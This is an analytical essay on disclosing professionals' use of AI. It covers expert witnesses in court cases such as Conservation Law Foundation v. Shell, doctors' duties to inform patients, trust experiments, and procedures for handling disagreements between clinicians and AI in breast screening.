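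#### Filtering thousands of documents

*Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell* is the closest a court has come to ruling on research-only use. The Foundation, an environmental group, is suing Shell over an oil storage terminal in Connecticut. Its expert is the historian of science Naomi Oreskes. The law firm Dechert reports that she uploaded the documents Shell handed over in discovery to GPT-4o on a private server and used prompts to pick out the relevant ones.

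Shell asked for the prompts, and on 18 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered the Foundation to produce them. No federal court seems to have required this of an expert before. ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, describes the order as treating the prompts as part of the expert's methodology, which Rule 26 makes discoverable. It also notes that the judge ruled in a short docket entry with no written opinion, so other courts have little reasoning to follow. On 3 June, the district court put the order on hold while it considers the Foundation's objection.

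The Foundation's objection may not settle whether prompts used for filtering are part of an expert's method, which is the question other experts care about. According to Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert’s AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026), the Foundation argues that the prompts don't exist, that an agreement between the parties protected them, that Shell never formally requested them and that Shell's motion was late. The Foundation could win on any of these grounds without the court deciding that question.

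Expert witnesses should probably have to disclose AI they used only for research. eDiscovery Today's *Enviro Group Can't Delay* (2026) reports that Shell, in opposing the stay, argued that AI "is not entitled to any special, unwritten discovery rules". This is a fair point when an expert uses AI to filter documents. If a research assistant had picked out the documents, the other side could reasonably ask what instructions the assistant had followed. The instructions matter because a filter can do exactly what the expert asked and still mislead her. A prompt asking for documents that show a company knew about a risk could leave out the ones in which its engineers investigated the risk and concluded that it was small. However carefully the expert reads the selected documents, she can't tell from them what was left out.

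She can check some of the rejected documents, but this gives less reassurance than one might expect. Suppose a filter passes 1,000 documents out of 40,000. The expert reads a random sample of 300 of the 39,000 it rejected and finds nothing relevant. If 1% of the rejected documents were relevant, she would have had only about a 5% chance of this result:

(1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 0.05

So she can be fairly confident that less than 1% of the rejected documents are relevant. But 1% of 39,000 is 390 documents, so even if all 1,000 documents that passed were relevant, the filter could have missed more than a quarter of the relevant material. To lower the limit to 0.1%, or 39 documents, she would have to read about 3,000 rejected documents and again find no relevant ones.

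A useful declaration would therefore give the tool and its version, the prompts, how many documents the tool was given and how many it kept, and what the expert did to check the rejected ones. This might take half a page, but the other side would learn much more from it than from a sentence saying that she had used AI to help review the documents.

The English proposal has a gap when solicitors, rather than the expert, use AI to filter documents. Lawyers already use software to sort documents when the parties exchange them, and English courts have accepted this since the 2016 case *Pyrrho*. The Council recommends no new rules for that stage, although a separate working group is still looking at it. An expert who runs the filter herself has to declare it, but if the solicitors run it and send her 1,000 documents, she may have nothing to declare, because the proposed guidance covers her own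 use of AI. The risk to her opinion is the same, or perhaps greater when the lawyers choose the prompt. Experts should ask how the documents they receive were chosen, and include the answer in their reports.

#### Summarising papers left unread

Suppose the radiologist gives a chatbot 40 papers and reads its summaries. What she should disclose depends on how she uses them. If they help her choose six papers to read in full, she has used AI as a filter, and everything above applies. If she also bases part of her opinion on the summaries of the 34 papers she didn't read, the AI has done some of the analysis for her.

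The Academy's guidance draws a similar line. It classes summarising documents as low-risk when this is unlikely to amount to "material analysis on which the expert's opinion will be based", which it classes as high-risk. Under the guidance, an expert should tell her lawyers about any high-risk use before she starts, and keep a record of her prompts.

Disclosure only partly solves this problem. A summary may give a study's main result correctly but leave out that the readers were trainees, or that the researchers excluded the faintest bleeds. Those details could determine whether the study applies to this patient's scan. If the radiologist discloses that she relied on a summary, the other side knows what to challenge, but she still can't answer questions about the study. The only full solution is for her to read any paper that her opinion depends on.

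An expert who cites all forty papers as if she had read them is doing something worse, because her reference list misrepresents the basis of her opinion. The same would be true if a junior colleague had written the summaries, so the problem doesn't depend on any rule about AI.

#### Checking a calculation

This seemingly harmless use of AI led to one of the strictest American decisions, *Matter of Weber* (2024), in the Surrogate's Court of Saratoga County, New York. The case concerned a trustee who had kept a property in the Bahamas instead of selling it. An expert who calculated the trust's losses said he had used Microsoft Copilot to cross-check his figures. He couldn't remember what he had typed, or explain how Copilot worked or what sources it had relied on.

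The judge himself asked Copilot on three court computers what $250,000 invested in a particular fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. He got $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before introducing it, and that the court should hold a hearing on whether it is reliable enough to admit.

The three answers differ by only about 0.3%. That would be close enough to catch a misplaced decimal point, which is the kind of error a quick check is for, but not to confirm a damages figure that anyone with the fund's price history and a spreadsheet can work out correctly. The main problem in *Weber* was that the expert offered the check as a reason to believe his figures but had no record of it.

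The ruling comes from a county-level court, so it doesn't bind most other judges. It also concerns evidence that AI generated, which doesn't include a paper that a chatbot found or, arguably, a calculation that an expert did herself and then checked privately with AI.

Under the English proposal, using AI to check a calculation could count as influence because it affects the "evaluation" of the content. A sensible reading would depend on what the AI found and what the expert did with it. If the AI got the same answer and she never mentions it, or if it found an error and she corrected it, the other side loses nothing by not knowing, because they can redo the calculation. But if she tells the court that AI confirmed her result, she should disclose the prompt, the answer and how many times she asked. If the AI got a different answer and she kept her own, she has to address the disagreement.

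### Disclosing every use

A simpler rule would require experts to disclose all AI use and let the court decide what matters. The best argument for it is that experts may misjudge whether AI has influenced them. The pathologists described earlier moved towards the AI's estimates without adopting them, and many probably couldn't have said by how much. An expert who has to declare only what influenced her will leave out any influence she didn't notice.

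An expert witness may understate her use of AI. In *Cornwall Council v M*, the social worker's first report didn't mention AI. The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) explains that in a later report, in answer to questions about AI, she said she had used Copilot in a limited way and not for her professional analysis. When she gave evidence in court, it emerged that Copilot had written one whole report from her notes.

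Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the judge had no significant concern about the expert using Copilot for transcription and grammar. But he was troubled that the AI had produced the report's analysis, structure and development, in language quite unlike hers. Two reports contained Copilot's comments on its own drafts, including a remark that one version was more likely to withstand cross-examination. The judge gave her evidence little weight, partly because it lacked rigour and partly because of the AI.

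The case is a good reason to distrust vague assurances about AI, but weaker support for a rule requiring experts to disclose every use. The social worker did disclose that she had used AI, but her account was wrong, which came to light through questioning and text she had forgotten to delete. A broader duty to disclose would have led to another general statement unless it had also required her to keep her drafts and hand them over.

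The Council also raised the argument that not disclosing AI use undermines the level playing field between experts. This is hard to assess. An expert with a good AI tool may be able to search in an afternoon what takes her opponent a week. Disclosing the tool wouldn't save him that time, although it might encourage him to use a similar one.

The first objection to universal disclosure is that it would cover trivial uses of AI. The Academy points out that internet search engines and document-review software increasingly contain AI, and that this is often not obvious. An expert who strictly followed a duty to disclose every use would have to mention almost every search. Before long, nearly all reports would contain the same sentence, and judges would learn to skip it. The sentence would not help them distinguish the radiologist who used AI to find two papers from an expert who let a chatbot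 choose her evidence.

Disclosure also costs money, mostly after the declaration. An expert can write a sentence about AI in a minute, but it invites the other side to ask for the chats. In *Laake v. 3M*, the chat history ran to some 350 pages. At two minutes a page, one lawyer would need nearly twelve hours to read it, and lawyers on both sides and the opposing expert would all want to. This would be a minor expense in a dispute worth millions, but in a small injury claim it could exceed the cost of the expert's report. Gowling WLG also mention that some respondents to the Council's consultation feared side disputes about whether a given tool counts as AI.

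Disclosure may also discourage experts from using AI, much as a duty to report divergences might. Lewis Silkin make this point about the broad definition of influence, though mainly in relation to witness statements. Experts who worry that judges will trust them less after a disclosure have a further reason to avoid AI. Those who avoid it for research would search less widely and be less likely to find a study that contradicts them. Lord Neuberger, a former president of the UK Supreme Court, predicts in his foreword to the Academy's guidance that in some fields people will soon face criticism for *not* using AI.

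These objections are mostly about having to explain and hand over everything. They apply much less to keeping records, since most chatbots save conversations automatically and an expert can export one in a few seconds. The Academy recommends that experts keep a running note of how they used AI, what they did with the output and what checks they made, and that they also keep the prompts for high-risk uses. Keeping the prompts for all uses would be safer, because an expert often can't tell at the start of a case which search will matter.

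With those records in place, the duty to disclose could depend on whether someone looking for a mistake in the opinion would need to know about the AI to find it. They wouldn't need to know for the two studies the radiologist read and cited, so she could mention the search in a sentence, as Smith's advice suggests, and add more only if the other side had a specific reason to ask. If she relied on a summary or a filtered set of documents, they would need to know, and she should explain the method in the report without waiting for a request.

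The Rule Committee could make this much easier for experts by giving examples. The Council has already recommended that the rules on witness statements identify which activities can amount to influence, and a similar list for experts could address searching, filtering, summarising and checking. Without one, cautious experts will declare every search, while less cautious ones will treat selecting the evidence as only research.

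## Whether to tell patients and clients that AI was used

A doctor can use AI in much the same ways as an expert witness. Before an appointment, she might ask a chatbot which drugs interact with a blood thinner, or have software estimate her patient's risk of a stroke. Unlike the witness, she won't face cross-examination about it, but her patient has to decide whether to take her advice and may want to know where it came from.

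Most ethicists who have written about this think a doctor who uses AI has to tell the patient. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, calls this view the disclosure thesis and rejects the four arguments he finds for it. He asks only whether a doctor who says nothing does something wrong. In AITEC Podcast's *When Your Doctor Uses AI—Should They Tell You?*, he agrees that there are many reasons to think disclosure would be good. His paper covers only decision-support systems that stay fixed after regulators assess them, so his conclusions don't automatically extend to a general chatbot that its maker can update at any time.

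### Four arguments for a duty to disclose

The risk argument is that medical AI can harm patients in ways they should know about. *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks* (Kiener, 2020) lists cyberattacks, systematic bias, and mismatches between the system's assumptions and a patient's situation. Hatherley thinks the risk of cyberattacks is exaggerated, because people who feed manipulated data to medical software mostly want insurance money, and simple detectors are good at spotting the manipulation. He sees a double standard in requiring doctors to disclose an AI's bias, since nobody requires them to warn patients about their own prejudices. If a system performs badly in a new hospital, he thinks the hospital should restrict it or not use it until it has proved reliable. Asking patients to accept the risk takes responsibility away from the people who could reduce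 it.

This last point is good, but the duty to disclose still applies in the meantime. A surgeon should use the safest technique available and still tell the patient about the remaining danger. If a hospital uses a tool that nobody has tested on patients like the one being treated, the hospital is at fault, and the patient has even more reason to want to know.

The rights argument comes from Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, who think patients have a right to refuse AI involvement in their diagnosis because they can have rational concerns about how medical AI will affect society. Patients can use that right only if they know AI is involved. Hatherley replies that this reasoning would give patients far too many rights. People also have rational concerns about managed care, in which American insurers limit treatment to control costs, but they have no right to opt out of it. And once X-ray and MRI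 machines contain machine learning, a hospital might have to keep a second set of equipment for patients who object.

These are strong objections to a right to AI-free care, but a patient who only wants to be told is asking for much less. Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 members of patient councils at an American hospital network for *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*. On a five-point scale, average agreement was 4.48 for informing all patients about AI in their care, but only 3.33 for letting patients opt out. The group was small and unusually well educated, but its answers show that people can want to know about the use of AI without wanting the option to refuse it.

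According to the materiality argument, AI use is relevant enough to a patient's decision that consent isn't informed unless the patient knows about it. Jessica Findley and colleagues think AI use probably is that relevant, because many patients would decide differently if they knew. Hatherley answers that patients' preferences can't determine what doctors owe them. Even if many patients in a homophobic society would refuse a gay doctor, he argues, doctors wouldn't have to disclose their sexuality. He adds that a *reasonable* patient wouldn't have an irrational aversion to algorithms, and that nobody had shown that people avoid doctors who use AI, rather than AI itself.

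Experiments described below have since found that people rate such doctors lower, but the homophobia example still shows why that isn't enough to create a duty to disclose. A patient can, however, have better reasons than prejudice for caring about AI. Unlike her doctor's sexuality, whether anyone has tested the software on people like her affects how likely the advice is to be right. Patients' views also vary a lot. *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 51 Belgian patients, of whom 45% were willing to use AI tools in their own diagnosis, 45% were unsure and 10% were unwilling. In interviews, some wanted more information so that they could stay involved, while others preferred to rely on their doctors.

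The autonomy argument for disclosure is that software can contain value judgements the patient doesn't share. IBM's Watson for Oncology favoured treatments that extend life over those that preserve its quality. DreaMed Advisor Pro, which recommends insulin doses, aims for tight control of blood sugar, although this can cause dangerous lows that some patients would rather avoid. Hatherley points out that a textbook can have the same bias, and that a doctor who knows about the bias can discuss it with the patient. Disclosure doesn't help when nobody can explain the software's answer, because the doctor can still only say that the answer came from the AI.

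He is right that "I used AI" tells the diabetic patient very little. "This dose keeps your sugar down, but you may have more lows" is much more useful because it gives the patient something to object to. But the doctor may not know which outcomes the software gives more weight. She then can't explain the trade-off, and mentioning the AI may be the patient's only clue to it. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a thesis that defends a duty to disclose, bases its informed-consent argument on systems that recommend treatments. This is sensible, since value judgements matter more in choosing a treatment than in reading a scan.

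### Giving the patient reasons

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, discuss transparency to the doctor and set aside what the doctor owes the patient. They call a system transparent if a doctor can realistically find out why it made its recommendation. In their example, a doctor favours one treatment and the AI recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates and finds a genetic risk she had overlooked, so she changes her mind for a reason she understands. She couldn't have learned that reason from an opaque system, even an accurate one.

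This argument is about how to design software, and it doesn't show that doctors must announce their use of AI. But the same reasons can help patients. Lim and colleagues discuss Hal, for whom an AI recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy, largely because he plays badminton. They suggest that badminton, though it sounds like an absurd reason, may stand in for an active life, and that the doctor could use it to start a conversation about what Hal values. Hal also needs the reason, much more than the name of the software, to assess the advice critically. If he hears it, he can say that he gave up badminton years ago.

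### Textbooks, laboratories and chatbots

Hatherley takes his most general objection to disclosure from the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen, who questions why doctors should tell patients about AI when they don't list the other things they draw on, such as half-remembered lectures, journal articles and their last thirty patients.

Doctors have good reasons not to list their sources for patients. The patient needs to hear about risks and alternatives, and a long list would make these harder to notice. The doctor has also weighed the sources and can take responsibility for the conclusion. Laboratory tests are slightly different, because a doctor rarely checks the chemistry and may not know how it works. She can rely on the result because someone has measured how often the test is wrong and the laboratory checks its machines.

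Some uses of AI are much like consulting a textbook. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a focus-group study, a bioinformatician asked whether a doctor on call at night should have to disclose that she looked something up, and worried that not looking it up was the greater danger. If a doctor asks a chatbot about a drug interaction and confirms the answer in the official prescribing information, the patient gains almost nothing from hearing about the chatbot.

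Other uses of AI are less like consulting a textbook, though it is hard to find a difference that applies only to AI. AI tools vary in reliability, and a well-tested head-CT tool resembles a laboratory test, while a chatbot that changes its answer between runs does not. Unlike a textbook, an AI assessment is about a particular patient, but so are a blood test and a colleague's opinion.

Familiarity matters because people assume that doctors read books and send blood to laboratories, but may not suspect that they use a chatbot. *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* points out that a patient who dislikes AI might therefore never think to ask. Saying nothing misleads patients only if they assume AI wasn't used, so this difference between AI and more familiar tools should shrink as AI becomes ordinary.

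Privacy is probably the clearest difference between using a chatbot and reading a textbook, because pasting a patient's notes into a chatbot may send them to an outside company. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* argues that patients have no unrestricted right to choose a clinician's reasoning aids but have strong claims over the disclosure of their health information. This privacy concern isn't unique to AI, though, since outside laboratories also receive patients' information.

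A doctor who has an untested chatbot assess a patient's notes combines all of these features, and if she relies on its answer she should tell the patient. A doctor who uses it only to find a paper, which she then reads herself, usually doesn't need to. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* makes a similar distinction, and would generally exempt routine grammar editing but require disclosure of patient-specific risk estimates and lists of options that AI has ranked. Stein and colleagues propose three levels, disclosure, assent and consent, based on the clinical risk and how much say the patient needs.

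### What the law requires

General consent law leaves the question fairly open. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* explains that some US states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable physician would disclose, while others require them to disclose what a reasonable patient would consider significant. Under the first test, a doctor's duty could grow because her colleagues start telling their patients about AI. *Ten years on*, a review of the law since *Montgomery*, reports that English courts haven't yet had to decide whether doctors must disclose the risk that a machine-learning recommendation rests on wrong or inapplicable data.

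Some places have more specific rules. Since January 2025, California has required health providers to label messages that generative AI has written about a patient's health, and to explain how to reach a person. The rule doesn't apply if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including recommendations based on a patient's record, to tell their patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* describes two European rules, one in the EU's AI Act that has applied since 2 August 2026 and a broader one in Italy's Law 132 of 2025.

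The last column below applies these rules to a doctor who asks an AI system for a diagnosis based on a patient's record, then explains her conclusion in person.

| Rule | When the patient must be told | Does it cover this doctor? |
|---|---|---|
| California | AI writes a health message and no licensed provider reviews it | No |
| Texas | A practitioner uses AI for diagnosis | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | The patient interacts directly with AI | No |
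| Italy | AI plays a part in the patient's care | Yes |

The California and EU rules mainly protect people from mistaking software for a person. They don't cover AI's influence on a doctor's judgement, which is harder for a patient to notice. The New Zealand guidance described earlier does cover this, but only for high-risk AI.

Surveyors have a stricter disclosure standard than many doctors. Since 9 March 2026, the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors has required its members to tell clients in writing and in advance when and for what purpose they will use AI, if its output will have a material impact on the service. Advance notice suits surveying because the client signs terms before the work starts and can go to another firm. A patient who arrives in an emergency department with a head injury has little opportunity to act on the same information.

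### What disclosure does to trust

Professionals have a selfish reason not to disclose AI use. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and in each one people trusted someone less after learning that that person had used AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports drops in trust of 16% when students learned that a professor had used AI for grading, 18% when investors read a firm's advertisement that disclosed AI use, and 20% when clients learned that a graphic designer had used it. Saying that AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had reviewed the output, didn't prevent the drop. Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use.

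Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* describes a follow-up with 94 participants that used a letter from a managing director dismissing an employee. Some participants saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in him was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. Many people would find it cold to use a chatbot to write a dismissal letter, so the result may not apply to a doctor who uses AI to check a diagnosis.

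Medical experiments have found a penalty too. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 US adults advertisements for family doctors. Willingness to make an appointment averaged 3.61 out of 5 when the advertisement didn't mention AI, 3.32 when the doctor used it for administration, and about 3.15 when the doctor used it for diagnosis or treatment. Across ratings of competence, trustworthiness, empathy and willingness to make an appointment, the AI groups differed from the group whose advertisement didn't mention AI by 0.16 to 0.41 standard deviations.

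A second experiment, *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026), compared doctors who said they used AI with doctors who said they never did. The 1,030 participants were less willing to follow treatment plans from the doctors who used AI, which is more worrying than a lost appointment. But "never uses AI" may itself attract patients, and an advertisement gives them little else to judge by. Patients who have known their doctor for ten years may react differently.

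Colleagues may judge a doctor's use of AI more harshly than patients do. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins rated a physician who recommended a new drug for a patient with diabetes. Their average rating of the physician's clinical skill was 5.93 out of 7 when AI wasn't mentioned, 4.99 when the physician used generative AI to check the decision, and 3.79 when it was the main decision-making tool. Those drops are about 0.6 and 1.5 standard deviations. The raters still thought such tools were useful for making accurate assessments, so a doctor could lose colleagues' respect for using a tool they consider helpful.

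Disclosing AI use doesn't always reduce trust. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), machine-learning experts rated research summaries as more trustworthy and of better quality when they knew about the AI's involvement. When they were unsure who had written a summary, they looked for robotic phrases instead of judging the science. Many of these experts already favoured disclosure, and patients may not.

The penalty might fade as AI becomes routine, but there is reason not to count on this. Schilke and Reimann, who found that people saw the director's practice as unusual, think this raises doubts about his commitment and sincerity. But the earlier experiments found a drop even among people who often used AI, and in the 2026 study of doctors the penalty was mostly larger among participants under 45, although that age comparison was exploratory.

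### Why professionals stay silent

Suppose disclosing AI use costs a professional an amount *c* in lost trust, exposure by someone else costs a larger amount *e*, and the chance of exposure is *q*. Silence then costs *q* × *e* on average, so it is cheaper than honesty whenever:

*q* < *c*/*e*

If being found out harms professionals twice as much as disclosing that they used AI, they can expect less harm from staying silent as long as the chance of being found out is below 50%. For a doctor who consults a chatbot on her own phone, the chance is probably far below that. This explains why appeals to honesty may not work, though it doesn't justify her silence.

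Careful users have this incentive too, since the physician who only used AI to check a decision also lost standing. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) makes a related argument about researchers, based on the economics of adverse selection, in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. If readers can't tell careful AI use from careless use, careful researchers gain little by disclosing it, so voluntary disclosure is unlikely to become a reliable standard.

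Requiring everyone who uses AI to disclose it would help only partly. Those who are honest about it would no longer look worse than those who hide it, and disclosure might come to seem normal. But patients could still prefer doctors who don't use AI. And if many people ignored the rule, those who obeyed it would still look worse than those who didn't, which is why Schilke and Reimann say that any mandate needs robust enforcement.

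Academic publishing shows that a disclosure rule may achieve little by itself. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) reports that journal policies on AI are widespread, but that the share of published articles with a visible disclosure had risen from about 0.01% in early 2023 to only 0.43%. It is hard to believe that more than 99% of authors had nothing to disclose. A strict ban can discourage disclosure further, because a peer reviewer who has used AI against a journal's rules can't say so without admitting to a violation.

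Enforcement is also harder in a clinic. An essay from the University of Arizona suggests that the threat of exposure can make people comply with a disclosure rule if organisations enforce it with tools such as AI detectors. But AI detectors look for AI-written text, so they would miss a doctor who asked a chatbot for a diagnosis and then wrote her own notes. A hospital could check the logs of its approved software, but if staff are penalised only for logged use, they have a reason to use AI on their phones instead.

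It would probably work better for the hospital to tell all its patients which AI tools it uses and what for, so that no doctor faces the consequences of being honest alone. A doctor would then need to raise the subject herself only when AI substantially affected her advice in a way the notice didn't cover. The hospital would also have to accept that the notice doesn't excuse it if a tool causes harm. Hatherley worries that disclosure could become like the terms and conditions people accept without reading, and that hospitals and developers could then blame patients for having agreed.

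## Procedures for finding, recording and settling divergences

A hospital that tells patients which AI tools it uses still has to decide what its staff should do when they disagree with a tool's result. A sensible procedure has five steps. The professional records her own view, looks at the AI result, logs what she changed and why, and refers any material divergence to a second person. Later, someone checks which assessment was correct.

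### The five steps

The radiologist first reads the head CT without the software's marks. She saves her answer, "no bleed", and how sure she is of it, in a form she can add to but not edit. This stops the AI from shaping her first reading, and nobody has to rely on her memory of it. The step takes her a little time, and it is hard to do properly if the software also moves urgent scans up the list. She can infer from a scan's early position that the software flagged something, and fingerprint examiners were influenced by the order of a list even when they ignored the scores. The hospital could also move up a few unflagged scans to make position a less reliable clue, but this would slightly delay the others.

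Next, the software shows its result, and the log stores the output, the software version and whether the software analysed the scan. The last item is easy to overlook. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that in GEMINI, a Scottish breast-screening study, an old coding error kept the images of 4,992 women, 29% of those eligible, from reaching the AI. In a log that records only flags, those cases would look like agreement.

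The radiologist then looks again and records a final answer with a short reason that another person can check, such as "calcification, also on last year's scan". She does this whether or not she has changed her mind, so that agreeing with the AI isn't the easier option. With both answers on file, the hospital can count how often the AI corrected a mistake and how often it caused one.

If the first reader can't explain a divergence that could change the patient's care, a second person reads the scan. This rule is narrower than Kempt and Nagel's, which covers every contradiction. It means the first reader doesn't have the final say on her own reading, but it takes up a colleague's time. How much time depends mostly on how readily the software raises flags.

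Finally, someone compares both answers with what happened to the patient. Without this check, a hospital can collect thousands of overrides and never learn whether they were good ones. The check can take years, because a missed cancer may not show up until the next screening. It should also include a sample of cases where the radiologist and the software agreed.

### Who should go first?

The evidence that doctors are more accurate when they answer before seeing an AI's analysis is weak. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 US doctors to see a GPT-4 analysis of written cases either before or after giving their own answers. Doctors who saw the AI first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group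 scored 8.9 points higher. Answering first also took about a minute longer per case, though that difference wasn't statistically significant.

The comparison wasn't quite fair to the human-first order. Doctors in that group pasted their own answers into the chatbot along with the case. Like the models Lopez and colleagues tested, the chatbot was influenced by these answers, even though it was instructed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had entered them and 3% when the doctor hadn't.

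The human-first order showed what the AI changed. Doctors' scores on diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of their 146 cases after they saw the AI's analysis, and fell in 12. The AI-first group had no earlier answers to compare, so nobody could count such changes there.

People who answer first may also hold on to a wrong answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 participants who had already answered. Those least sure of their answer switched to the AI's 82% of the time, compared with 36% for those who were surest. More confident participants were still less likely to switch when the analysis adjusted for who was right. Everyone in this analysis answered first, so it can't show whether doing so made them more stubborn.

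Two studies of kidney specialists suggest the benefits and drawbacks of having clinicians judge a case before they see the AI's assessment. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's suggestions. Clinicians with AI had the right diagnosis among their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% without it and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. Samhammer, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *Nothing works without the doctor*, describe an experiment in which doctors predicted kidney transplant outcomes, first on their own and then with an AI that had outperformed them, and were no more accurate with its help.

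If people are poor at deciding when to defer to an AI, a procedure can spare them that decision. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The paper simulates this by pairing existing human judgements from ten datasets, on topics including skin cancer, colonoscopy, fake news and rearrest. In the simulation, the procedure was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice.

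The gain came from how the disagreements ended:

| Who settles the disagreement | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the AI's answer | 34% | 80% |
| A second person, without seeing it | 71% | 47% |

People who saw the AI's answer mostly kept their own, which helped only when the AI was wrong. On these figures, the tiebreaker does better overall if the AI is right in more than about 47% of disagreements. In the ten datasets, it was right in about 62%. In the Stockholm head-scan data, flags on scans that the radiologist had called normal were right at least 30% of the time, which may be too low for a tiebreaker to improve accuracy. But a missed bleed and a false alarm lower accuracy equally, and a hospital wouldn't consider them equally bad. The method also needs a second person in about a third of cases, and it did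 worse than AI advice with explanations at spotting fake hotel reviews, a task where people were barely better than chance.

The best reason for the radiologist to read the scan before seeing the AI's result is to preserve an independent view that someone can check later. Mock jurors were also more lenient toward radiologists who read first. When a delay could hurt the patient, the radiologist should look at the AI's flag immediately.

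### Dismissed flags in breast screening

Breast screening is the best place to see what happens to divergences, because many European programmes have two people read each mammogram and send disagreements to a third reader or a panel, a step called arbitration. Several programmes have now added AI and counted how often people dismissed what only the AI had flagged.

In GEMINI, two people read each mammogram as usual, and the AI's result appeared only if it recommended recalling a woman whom they had cleared. This happened for 1,345 of 10,889 women. The reviewers recalled 55 of them for more tests, and 11 had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra review increased the number of cancers found by about 10%. The reviewers dismissed the other 1,290 flags, 54% of them because the area hadn't changed since an earlier mammogram and 30% because it looked benign. Three years of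 follow-up will show how many of these 1,290 women had a cancer that appeared before their next screening.

*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* describes an earlier project of the same kind, which found 24 more cancers by recalling 70 more women.

Swedish radiologists seem to have recalled too few of the women whose mammograms were flagged only by an AI. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports a 2025 analysis of the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which a panel discussed every mammogram flagged by the AI or either of two radiologists. The panel recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist. Of the women recalled, 22% in the AI group had cancer, compared with 3.4% in the radiologist group. Multiplying these figures gives about 10 cancers for every 1,000 AI-only flags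 and 5 for every 1,000 flags from a single radiologist, even though the panel was three times as likely to act on the radiologist's flags.

The dismissed AI flags may still have included few cancers, since the AI could have flagged a few obvious tumours, which the panel recalled, and many harmless spots. The researchers also suggest that the signs in AI-flagged images may be harder for a radiologist to see. They plan to check how many of the women whose flags were dismissed later developed cancer.

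How often people accept a flag depends heavily on the software's threshold. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on a German system that alerts a radiologist only after she has called a highly suspicious scan normal. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and rejected 1,156. The 1,077 they accepted led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, though the second radiologist might have caught some of those cancers anyway. About 9% of the alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 0.8% of the flags in GEMINI, where the software flagged a much larger share of women. A department that wants its staff to take flags seriously could start by raising the threshold, but it would probably miss some cancers.

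The clearest count of cancers that an AI flagged and human readers dismissed comes from two London screening centres. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took old mammograms from 45,602 women whose later health they knew, and replaced the second human reader with Google's AI. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the cases as they would in the clinic. They overruled the AI's recommendation to recall 2,307 women who didn't have cancer and 93 who did. Of those 93 cancers, the original screening had found 13, symptoms revealed 28 before the next screening, and the next screening found 52.

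Of the 2,400 women, 80 (3.3%) had a cancer that nobody found until later. That is about four times the rate among all the women in the study, so a dismissed flag did indicate a higher risk. But acting on every dismissed flag would have meant recalling 2,400 women to find at most 93 cancers, or one for every 26 women recalled. Under the study's normal arbitration, about one recalled woman in five had cancer. Most of the dismissals were reasonable, though some had serious consequences. At one centre every recall went to arbitration, so the first human reader had agreed with the AI about some of these women.

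The AI was also sometimes right by luck. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of those the AI had marked the wrong place. An arbiter who saw nothing suspicious at the mark was correct about that spot. In another 20 cases the AI had marked the cancer but also other areas, which may have distracted the arbiters. The arbiters could also compare earlier mammograms, which the AI didn't analyse.

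Arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early. Before arbitration, the AI or the first reader had flagged 34% of the cancers that were found at the next screening, compared with 13% for two human readers. Afterwards, the figures were 8.1% and 5.5%. Replacing the second reader with the AI halved the number of ordinary readings, but arbitrations rose by 22% at one centre and 142% at the other. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by 36% to 44%.

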